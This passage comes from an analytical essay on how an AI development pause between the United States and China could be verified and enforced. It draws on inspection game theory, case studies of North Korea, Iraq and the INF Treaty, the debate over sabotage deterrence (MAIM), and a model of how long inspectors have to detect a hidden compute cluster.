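At that cutoff, the inspected party is indifferent between complying and cheating, so if both sides choose at the same time, it sometimes cheats, as in the basic game. In Avenhaus and Zamir's numerical examples, cheating becomes more common as alarms become more harmful to the inspector, who is then reluctant to call one.

*Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's textbook *Compliance Quantified*, notes that inspected parties nearly always comply and that both sides want to avoid false alarms, so it studies inspectors who credibly announce their strategy in advance. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) solve such a game in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*. The inspector announces which observations will trigger an alarm. As before, the best rule has the false alarm probability that makes the inspected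 party indifferent between complying and violating, but the inspected party now complies.

If the announced rule works, nobody cheats, so every alarm is false, and both governments can work this out. The inspecting state still has to act on alarms, or the rule will stop deterring cheating. Acting would be much easier if the response were to request a visit rather than impose sanctions.

Repeated checks make it harder to choose a cutoff. A monthly test with a 5% false alarm probability has a 46% chance of accusing an honest state at least once in a year. For inspections with no fixed end, Avenhaus and Okada show that, under some assumptions about how losses change over time, an inspector can judge a rule by how long it takes on average to raise an alarm. On average, the monthly test would take 20 months to accuse an honest state and, if it detects cheating 60% of the time, less than two months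 to catch a cheating one.

### Faults that a cheat can blame

Cankaya argues that deterrence weakens if a cheat knows it can pass off whatever inspectors find as a malfunction. For example, if inspectors have a 60% chance of noticing something but the cheat can explain away half of what they notice, the effective detection probability is 30%, just below the 32% threshold.

Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of computations a day. If one honest computation in a million produced a mismatch, and the inspecting state treated every mismatch as cheating, it would make false accusations daily and the agreement would soon collapse.

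Cankaya is optimistic because a state that secretly breaks an agreement has to avoid detection every time, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind being seen can keep trying. Inspectors can therefore rely on several imperfect checks and random sampling. For example, a 5% chance of catching a cheat each month gives a 46% chance over a year.

An honest state runs the same 46% risk of a false alarm over a year of monthly tests, if each has a 5% false alarm probability. Repeating a check helps the inspector only if it is more likely to flag a cheat than an honest state, and a single detection is conclusive only if it has no innocent explanation. Cankaya also points out that an attacker could practise on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use only methods that had proved reliable there, so the chance of a slip might be small.

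Counting faults helps inspectors detect cheating, because a cheat can blame a malfunction once but not every week. Suppose an honest facility averages one unexplained mismatch a month, and the mismatches are independent. It would then have five or more in the same month by chance about once in 23 years. A cheat would have to keep its mismatches within the normal rate, which limits how much undeclared computing it can run.

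Nobody can make that calculation without knowing the normal rate. Cankaya wants extensive testing beforehand to find out which faults are common and what causes them. Cankaya also wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure in which the inspected state discloses more and more until they can attribute an anomaly to error or malice. The draft asks readers, among other questions, what that procedure should contain.

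### Turning suspicion into evidence

A challenge inspection might settle whether an undeclared warehouse holds chips, which data from a declared site can't do. Suppose that after an alarm, the inspecting state believes there is a 39% chance that the warehouse contains a hidden cluster, and that an inspection finds a cluster 80% of the time if one is there. If the inspectors find one, the suspicion is confirmed. If they find nothing, the probability falls to 11%.

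Visits also make it practical to raise alarms on weak evidence, because an honest state loses much less than L from a visit. If a visit lowers its payoff by 0.05, an α of 20% raises the threshold for deterrence only from 31.8% to 32.3%. With the chip accounts in the table, an α of 20% would catch 56% of attempts to hide 10,000 chips. If the follow-up then finds the cluster 80% of the time, the overall detection probability is 45%, which is enough to deter. The follow-up is the weakest step, because a gap in the accounts doesn't show where the chips are. If inspectors find the cluster only 40% of the time, the overall probability drops to about 23%, which is too low to deter.

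The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives every member the right to request a challenge inspection, which the state concerned has no right to refuse. No member is known to have used it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspected violator is backed by a great power (*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a report on a two-day research sprint with a database of arms control treaties). Under an agreement between the United States and China, the suspected violator would itself be a great power.

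Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies in computing data should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Automatic inspections are less insulting, and an inspecting state that fears a quarrel can't quietly ignore an alarm. But the trigger would need an agreed cutoff, and a state that knew the cutoff could try to stay just below it.

An innocent state may still want to refuse an inspection, because inspectors could see things unrelated to the agreement. The loss from refusing depends on how often other innocent states refuse. If cheating states refuse 90% of the time and honest states 10%, a refusal raises the rival's estimate of the probability of cheating from 39% to 85%. Above 79%, the rival does better by racing. The innocent state then gets a payoff of 1.0, the same as an exposed cheat, so it should accept any visit that would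 reduce its payoff by less than 1.5.

If honest states refuse half the time, a refusal raises suspicion only to 53%, and the rival stays in the agreement. Both honest states and cheats can then refuse with little consequence. Making visits routine, or treating refusal itself as a violation, protects honest states partly by removing the option to refuse.

### Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site in tunnels near the village of Kumchang-ri. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea had promised to freeze its nuclear weapons programme. According to *Kumchangni*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, South Korean reports described high-voltage wiring around an artificial lake, a large guard force, and an excavation big enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. An opposition lawmaker in Seoul said that the wiring, a dam and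 the presence of elite engineers proved the site was nuclear. He predicted that the installations there and at Taechon could extract enough plutonium for one weapon within six to 12 months of starting up.

Each of these signs had other possible explanations. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former State Department desk officer, drew on his travels in the country to argue that it put all sorts of things underground. He believed intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence American policy, and urged Washington to demand an inspection before drawing conclusions.

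NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that North Korea first said the tunnels were for storing food and asked for $300 million to allow an inspection. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* reports that, because of the suspicion, some members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil that the United States owed North Korea under the Agreed Framework. After four rounds of talks, the two governments agreed in March 1999 on a visit, and the United States promised a project to improve potato growing.

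Fourteen Americans inspected the North Korean site in May 1999. According to the State Department's statement, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they spent two days underground after an initial tour, measured and filmed every tunnel, and found mostly bare rock and no sign that equipment had ever been installed. The United States concluded that the site held no reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or unfinished, and that its size and layout were unsuitable for a reactor. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000), from Washington File, reports that a second team found the site unchanged a year later.

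The visit settled the original accusation but left some doubts. Sceptics pointed to satellite images of extra vehicles and people at the site beforehand, and suggested that North Korea had removed equipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. The State Department answered that construction had not reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would arrive. The tunnels supported that answer, since a finished reactor hall cannot quickly be turned back into bare rock. An emptied data centre would be harder to interpret, because its chips could be removed by lorry in days and the remaining transformers and cooling plant would also suit other industries.

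Accounts differ on whether North Korea lost or gained by granting access. NTI treats 600,000 tons of food aid as compensation for it, but American officials insisted that the aid was humanitarian. If NTI is right, this sets a bad precedent, because a state that can get aid by allowing visits to empty tunnels has a reason to dig more of them.

The clean result also provided very little information about the rest of the country. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

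### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Cankaya cites the episode as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. A declaration regime would produce the same kinds of evidence.

Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for uranium centrifuges, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that they were for artillery rockets. An Iraqi air force document also implied that about 6,500 chemical bombs, containing some 1,000 tonnes of agent, were unaccounted for. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, told the Security Council in February 2003 that nobody should conclude from this that the weapons existed, but that it remained possible that they did.

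The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Because no inspectors were present, Iraq could not prove this 12 years later. The MIRI draft counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, which would give states a strong reason to call inspectors before destroying chips. A state that scrapped chips before signing, or without inspectors afterwards, would have the same trouble as Iraq proving they were gone.

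Iraq did let inspectors in this time, under a Security Council resolution that required immediate access to any site. In less than four months, Blix's teams carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but they did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began supervising their destruction. The nuclear inspectors reported no sign of a revived programme. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003.

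How much the empty searches should have changed minds depends on how likely inspectors were to find hidden weapons. Suppose a government began 80% sure that Iraq had them. If each of ten independent visits had a 30% chance of finding them, ten clean results should have left the government 10% sure. If each visit had only a 5% chance, it should still have been 71% sure. Officials in Washington remembered that inspectors had missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, so they had some reason to assume a low chance of detection. But even a 5% chance doesn't justify growing more confident as searches come up empty, and some officials treated the lack of finds as proof of how well Iraq hid things.

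It is also unclear how much the evidence affected the decision to invade. Some members of the American government had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years, and better inspections might not have stopped them. Iraq had added to the suspicion by obstructing inspectors throughout the 1990s. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam wanted the sanctions lifted but also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have the weapons, so he had a reason not to clear himself completely.

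## Penalties for exposure and whether they are believable

A state whose hidden cluster is discovered loses nothing until another government penalizes it, and the penalty usually does some harm to the government imposing it. In the games so far, the loss on exposure (L) has followed automatically from discovery.

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains from cheating. Most of the debate at the time was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé developed the argument in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). Its central claim, quoted in Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, is that even very good inspection will not deter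 a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

To account for whether a penalty is believable, let r be the chance that the inspecting state responds after finding a cluster. With Gan's payoffs, hiding a cluster yields 3.2 − 2.2 × p × r on average, where p is the probability of detection, so p × r has to reach 32% to deter hiding. If the cheating state expects a response only half the time, p has to reach 64%. If it expects one less than 32% of the time, even certain detection does not deter it.

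Governments often have reasons to ignore violations. Iklé expected that an injured state might not want to risk its long-term policies by responding to a violation that had already succeeded. In Gan's game, returning to the race gives the injured state a payoff only 0.4 higher than waiting, so a government that would lose more than 0.4 in trade or another negotiation would do better to keep quiet.

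### What exposure costs each side

| Penalty | Cost to the cheat | Cost to the punisher |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed racing | 1.5 in Gan's payoffs (0.9 from the higher risk of catastrophe, 0.6 from dearer development) | The same 1.5, compared with an agreement that both sides keep |
| Loss of membership | Whatever the agreement provided, such as access to chips | A smaller agreement, worth less to those who remain |
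| Sanctions and chip cut-offs | Trade, and chips it cannot make itself | Lost exports and probable retaliation |
| Sabotage or attack | The hidden project, and perhaps declared ones too | Risk of retaliation and war |
| Damage to reputation | Less trust in later negotiations | Very little |

Iklé divided military responses into those that restore the situation that would exist without an agreement and those that go further. He thought restoration was a weak deterrent, because a cheat who expects nothing worse can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Under restoration, a cheat loses only the value it placed on the agreement. In Gan's model that loss is 1.5, but it is only 0.6 for a government that doesn't believe in AI catastrophe, and zero for one that preferred racing all along.

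Going further requires what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" from the injured state, which must spend more on defence and risk fiercer military competition. Even restoration may not be possible. Roberts points out that the United States was not going to answer Russian violations of the Biological Weapons Convention by rebuilding the arsenal it gave up in 1969.

Another weakness of renewed racing is that the threat is not believable against a small cluster. It is believable against a cluster that is about to produce a breakout, provided the inspecting state still has time to catch up. Suppose that state has proof of a hidden cluster with a 10% chance of producing a decisive lead. Its expected payoff is about 2.3 if it stays in the agreement and 1.0 if it races. Ending the agreement would leave it worse off, and the cheat knows this. An agreement therefore needs smaller penalties that a government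 would actually use.

Sanctions are the most obvious penalty. Iklé expected them to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and doubted that governments could sustain them for long. Roberts adds that a treaty's members rarely unite against cheating that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in making North Korea comply with its nuclear obligations, and East Asian states cared little about Iraq's compliance. AI might be different because a decisive lead would affect every country, but only if governments believed such a lead was possible.

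The United States has already used much of its power to cut off China's chip supply, which seems the natural sanction for a breach involving chips. It would have to relax its export controls as part of the agreement before it could threaten to restore them. China could also retaliate by limiting exports of rare earths, whose refining it dominates.

Iklé wrote that world opinion was impotent, partly "because memory is so short". Sharing the evidence is also difficult. According to Roberts, American allies doubted several of Washington's accusations, including its claim in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He also suspects that some allies found it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

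### Certainty, severity and the ceiling on punishment

A heavier penalty might compensate for a low chance of detection. The economist Gary Becker set out the general form of this trade-off in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). In his model, a person commits a crime if its expected benefit exceeds that of using the time and money in other ways. An offender who cares only about the average outcome fears a one in ten chance of a 1,000-euro fine as much as a certain fine of 100 euros. Police cost money, while a fine moves money from one person to another, so it seems cheaper to catch few offenders and fine them heavily.

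Whether detection or punishment deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Raising the chance of conviction by 1% deters risk-seeking offenders more than raising the penalty by 1% does, and the reverse is true for risk-averse offenders. A government that would gamble on a secret AI lead is probably more tolerant of risk than most, so better detection should deter it more than harsher penalties.

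Becker's trade of higher penalties for less detection also stops working once the offender has nothing left to lose. With Gan's gain of 0.7 from undetected cheating, deterrence requires a loss L of 2.8 if the detection probability is 20%, 6.3 if it is 10%, and 13.3 if it is 5%. But a government that spends 0.8 on cheating and then loses everything it values is only 3.3 worse off than if it had complied, so no penalty can deter it if the detection probability is below about 18%. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, complying is worth 4.3 instead of 2.5, the gain from cheating is 2.1, and the largest possible loss is 5.1. The minimum detection probability then rises to 29%.

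The maximum penalty for a powerful state is much smaller than total ruin. Nobody can fine the United States or China, and their nuclear weapons make invasion unthinkable. Sanctions that seriously hurt either would also hurt the countries imposing them. If other governments could add only 0.3 to the 1.5 from renewed racing, the deterrence threshold would fall from 32% to 28%.

### Membership as the penalty

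An agreement can create its own penalty by giving members something they would miss. A simple model offers an AI developer three options, which are to stay outside an agreement, to join and follow the rules, or to join and secretly break them. The value of membership grows with coverage, the share of the world's frontier AI capacity that is inside the agreement and credibly verified. The following values are illustrative:

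- Membership is worth 0.80 at full coverage and 0.48 at 60% coverage.
- Following the rules costs 0.20.
- Secretly breaking them gains the developer 0.45 (0.35 from the forbidden work, plus the 0.20 it saves on compliance, minus 0.10 for hiding).
- A cheat has a 50% chance of being sanctioned, and an honest member a 6% chance.

A cheat has a 50% chance of being sanctioned and an honest member a 6% chance, so a sanction reduces the cheat's expected payoff by 44% of its size more than the honest member's. The sanction must therefore be at least 0.45/0.44, or 1.02, to make honesty the better choice. Above 4.67, the 6% risk of a wrongful sanction would outweigh an honest member's gain from joining, so honest members would stay out. Better detection lowers the minimum without lowering the maximum, which makes it more useful than a heavier sanction. Reducing wrongful sanctions lowers the minimum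 and raises the maximum.

The value of membership affects whether a developer joins, but it deters cheating only if the sanction is expulsion, because a cheat who remains a member also gets the benefits. An expelled developer loses 0.48 at 60% coverage and only 0.80 at full coverage, well short of the 1.02 needed to deter cheating. If membership were worth 2 at full coverage, expulsion would be enough once coverage passed 51%. An agreement that relied on expulsion would therefore have to offer large benefits, perhaps including chips that members could not get elsewhere.

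Expelling a large member also damages the agreement. With a sanction of 1.46, which makes joining and honesty equally attractive, membership stops being worthwhile below 36% coverage. If coverage starts at 60%, the members can expel anyone with up to 24 percentage points of the world's capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, China has roughly a tenth of the world's computing power, so on this arithmetic the agreement would survive without China but not without the United States. In reality it would probably not survive the loss of either, because each would have joined mainly to restrain the other. The model does not capture this because it assumes that every extra point of coverage adds the same value.

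### From sanctions to force in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on force if milder penalties fail. A state that suspects a violation first notifies the other side, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the state that complained can take it to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

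Protective actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures, and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, a state should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that takes protective action must announce its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

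The council might deadlock because it includes the two states most likely to accuse each other. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this by letting any member take protective action if it has credible evidence, with the council reviewing the action afterwards. But a challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so China or the United States could veto a visit to a suspicious warehouse but not an air strike on it. An agreement meant to prevent war should make it easier to inspect the warehouse than to attack it.

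The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe. Scher and colleagues cite UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on its centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These are precedents for using force against weapons programmes, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A government that did might feel compelled to respond if foreign aircraft destroyed one of its data centres, even if it had agreed not to.

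Scher and colleagues also try to stop states from escaping punishment by leaving the agreement. A state must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable. It can still face protective actions if it later works towards superintelligence. They also suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let Washington and Beijing permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences. These would make punishment quick and easy, which brings r close to 1, but they would work only on chips that carry the mechanism. A cheating state would probably build its hidden cluster from chips without it, so the switch would punish the state by destroying its declared clusters. A false alarm could lead to the same damage to an innocent state.

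### Sabotage without a treaty

A threat of sabotage could exist without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that major powers may soon use this threat to deter one another from reckless AI projects, because the projects are vulnerable and rivals already have the means to attack them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The response would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks and broader hostilities. They present MAIM as both a description of where the rivalry is heading and a proposal for making it more stable, and deny that they are advocating attacks.

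*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a response from RAND, points out that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well take its chances. This is Iklé's objection to restoration, applied to AI. Suppose a hidden cluster costs its owner 0.1 and would certainly win control if nobody found it, and the inspecting state destroys any cluster it finds but otherwise keeps the agreement. G is then 1.2 and L is 0.1, so the deterrence threshold is 92%. If the cluster had a 10% chance of success, the threshold would be 23%, compared with 2% if discovery led to a race. Precise sabotage can therefore deter a project that is unlikely to succeed, but it hardly deters one that is likely to.

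David Abecassis makes a related argument in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), that sabotage would usually only delay an AI project. Developers can go back to the last good copy of a model, and even Stuxnet probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, both sides sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. If a delay is not enough to deter a state that expects to win everything, the other side has to threaten broader attacks, which are more likely to lead to war.

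Many critics focus on when sabotage should begin. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an incoming attack is an unmistakable trigger. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals' progress is harder to see than MAIM requires. Abecassis adds that the threat is circular, because a state would use it to demand inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry it out.

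Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race towards superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact limits. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that limit. They answer the RAND objection by arguing that threats are useful even against a determined state, because it has to spend resources protecting its project, which reveals its intentions. This is a reasonable case for making threats, but it leaves open the possibility that they won't prevent the project.

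A declaration regime would remove some of these difficulties. An undeclared cluster above the agreed size is a violation whatever its owner uses it for, so inspectors would not have to judge how close a model is to superintelligence. Abecassis recommends triggers of this kind, based on chip production or concentrations of computing power.

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage because their data centres are too big and hot to put underground. But a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in an ordinary building, and an attacker would have to know which one. Declared data centres would be much easier to hit, because their owners would have given the inspecting state their addresses. Some governments would hesitate to hand over the addresses for that reason.

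*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether leaders would actually pursue aggressive sabotage. It also notes that security at AI projects would need to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to get in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence by sabotage works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that it would probably be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving.

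### Penalties that provoke what they should prevent

If sabotage may fail and racing is unattractive, a government might consider war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing subjugation have sometimes launched preventive wars. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled the decision to launch such a war in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Attacking a rival that is arming makes sense only if the shift in power would harm the attacker more than the war would. If everyone can see what the rival is doing, war should be rare, because either the shift is too small to fight over or the rival knows that arming would provoke an attack and refrains. War becomes likely when the shift would be large and the attacker cannot tell whether it is under way.

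Gan's payoffs show how this could go wrong. Suppose that after an alarm the inspecting state believes there is a 39% chance that its rival has a cluster that would win control. Its expected payoff from waiting is about 1.76. An attack that removed any such cluster and kept the agreement in force would be worth 2.5 minus the losses from the war. The attack is therefore attractive if those losses are below 0.74, even though in 61% of such cases the attacker would be bombing a state that had complied. The losses from a war between nuclear powers would almost certainly be higher than that, but those from a war against a weaker state might not be.

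States that cannot compete in AI have more reason to go to war with those that can. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a state that can observe another's progress towards a bomb only imperfectly. The observer tolerates an early programme but goes to war when it comes to believe that success is near. If the same held for a hidden cluster, the danger of war would be greatest late in a training run, when the owner is also least willing to stop.

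A harsh penalty can make that reluctance worse. Suppose a caught state has spent 0.1 on its cluster. If it stops, it gets 2.4 minus the penalty. If it continues and succeeds, it gets 3.7 and is powerful enough to ignore the penalty. If it continues and fails, it gets 1.0 minus the penalty. The table shows how likely success has to be for continuing to be the better choice.

| Size of the penalty | State pays even if it stops | Stopping cancels the penalty |
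|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 52% |
| 1 | 38% | 65% |
| 2 | 30% | 72% |

A heavier penalty makes the state more willing to continue if it is penalised either way, but more willing to stop if stopping cancels the penalty. Forgiveness therefore seems better at getting a state to stop, but a state that expects it has little to fear from being caught, and its L falls back to the 0.1 it spent on the cluster. An agreement could compromise by imposing a moderate penalty on a state that stops and a much larger one on a state that continues. The inspecting state would have to convince the cheat that it would keep both promises.

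### Russia's 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, and on-site inspections continued until 2001. Some years later, Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials later said that Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher and separately at short range from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-range tests from fixed launchers for sea-based missiles. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

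The United States privately raised Russia's suspected violation of the INF Treaty in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia denied any violation and, once the United States had named the missile, said its range was 480 kilometres. By 2017 Russia was deploying the missile. That December, the United States imposed sanctions on two Russian companies that had worked on it and began research on a ground-launched missile of its own. NATO declared Russia in breach in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019, five years after its public accusation.

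American intelligence agencies detected this violation without any inspectors on the ground, so the failure came after detection. The sanctions were trivial for a country of Russia's size. The largest penalty was the end of the treaty, but Russia's government lost little that it valued, since Vladimir Putin had complained in 2007 that the treaty did not bind neighbours that had such missiles. Restoration did have some effect, since Russia then offered a moratorium on deploying the missiles in Europe if the United States also held back, but it abandoned that offer in 2025.

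The case is weaker evidence of American resolve than it seems, because the United States had another reason to leave the treaty. China was not a party and had built many missiles of the forbidden type. Without that incentive, the United States might have tolerated the violation for longer.

### North Korea's way out

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its nuclear material until 1992. The inspectors' measurements suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites that it suspected held nuclear waste. The following month, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice period ended.

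In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon but feared a war that could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea. It also prepared UN sanctions. That October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, which rewarded North Korea's nuclear freeze with fuel oil and the promise of two reactors less suited to making weapons. Robert Gallucci, the US negotiator, said sanctions were instrumental in North Korea's decision, according to Roberts. North Korean officials could equally have concluded that being caught had brought them oil and the promise of reactors.

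After the dispute over uranium enrichment in 2002, the United States and its partners stopped shipping oil to North Korea. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already served 89 of the required 90 days in 1993. The Security Council took no action over the withdrawal itself. It imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, and made them much harsher over the following decade, during which North Korea carried out five more tests.

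The sanctions did serious damage to North Korea's economy, so L was not small in material terms. But the harshest penalties came after it had the bomb, when attacking it had become far more dangerous, and China, its main trading partner, never let the economy collapse. The draft by Scher and colleagues would close the legal route by requiring a state to give up its clusters before leaving, but it could not make the other members enforce that rule against a state they were afraid to attack.

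Roberts surveyed the record in 2001 and found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime. Threats worked better on states that depended on the government making them. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on its military protection, to end their secret nuclear weapons programmes. South Korea gave up its attempt to buy a plant for extracting plutonium after Washington called the alliance into question. Taiwan also agreed to stop but later resumed some of the work, and the United States intervened again in 1988.

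## Time to detect and time to respond

If inspectors find a hidden cluster a week after its owner has gained a decisive lead, they are too late to change anything. The detection probability therefore counts only findings made within the response window, which runs from the start of a secret advance to the last moment when the other side can still respond to it.

The same inspectors can deter a slow project but not a fast one. With Gan's payoffs, deterrence requires a 32% chance of detection. A 5% chance of finding a hidden cluster each month gives a 46% chance over a 12-month window, but only 14% over a three-month window. The payoffs come from *Agreements Have a Clock*, which is mainly about the length of this window. Gan's central claim is that the window shrinks during a pause even if both countries comply.

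### How fast a follower catches up

In Gan's model, one country is six months behind the leader. Both pause, and then the follower secretly resumes. It makes progress through its own research, which speeds up as the follower gets more chips, and through diffusion, or learning from the leader's existing methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so progress from it slows as the follower gets closer.

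If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it draws level after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the start. When u is about 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead, or 12 months for a six-month lead.

Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project and calculated the other values from them. In the full model, where research accelerates, diffusion has to close 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured either number. In the simpler formula, diffusion's share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

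Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, because chip factories and data centres carry on as before. Research speed doubles every year, because it grows with the square root of computing power. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has the same gap to close but more chips, so its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

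A fixed standard for inspectors can become useless without anyone noticing. Gan gives the example of an agreement that promises to detect cheating within a year. If a follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, the inspectors have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

### The price of deterrence

Gan assumes that inspections produce findings at random times, at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one finding within w months is then 1 − e^(−mw).

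Cheating pays 3.2 if no finding arrives in time and 1.0 if one does, so it averages 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)), which is no better than the 2.5 from complying when mw is at least 0.383. In terms of the gain from undetected cheating (G) and the loss on exposure (L), the minimum rate of findings is

m = ln(1 + G/L) / w

To have a 32% chance of finding a secret project within a 12-month window, inspectors need a detection rate of 0.032 per month. At that rate, they would take 31 months on average to find it. Halving the window doubles the rate they need for the same chance.

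Monitoring also costs money. Gan assumes that each country pays 27 × m, where m is the number of findings a month. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. That rate deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the follower needs longer than that to catch up, the two countries can afford enough monitoring to deter each other from cheating.

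| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile between months 18 and 24, when its payoff falls below the 1.0 from an open race. Gan puts the date at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

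The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, cooperation ends in month 14.8, and if it needs two months, in month 10.9. Cooperation also ends in month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

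Even if the two countries spent the full value of their cooperation on monitoring, one that cheated from the first day would still have about a 51% chance of getting away with it.

### When returning to the race is not believable

Deterrence in this game depends entirely on the leader resuming its own programme after a finding, so Gan asks whether it would want to. Restarting wins back half of the control. That half is worth 2, and the country has a 60% chance of surviving, so the expected benefit is 1.2. Developing rather than waiting lowers the leader's payoff by 0.6, and the rise in the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40% lowers the expected value of survival by 0.2. The total loss of 0.8 is smaller than the benefit, so the threat is credible.

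The threat to race in response to cheating stops being believable if racing is much more dangerous. Holding Gan's other numbers fixed, the leader prefers to wait once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds 53%. Up to that point, a more dangerous race makes exposure worse for the cheat, so cheating is less attractive. Beyond it, the cheat knows that its rival won't respond.

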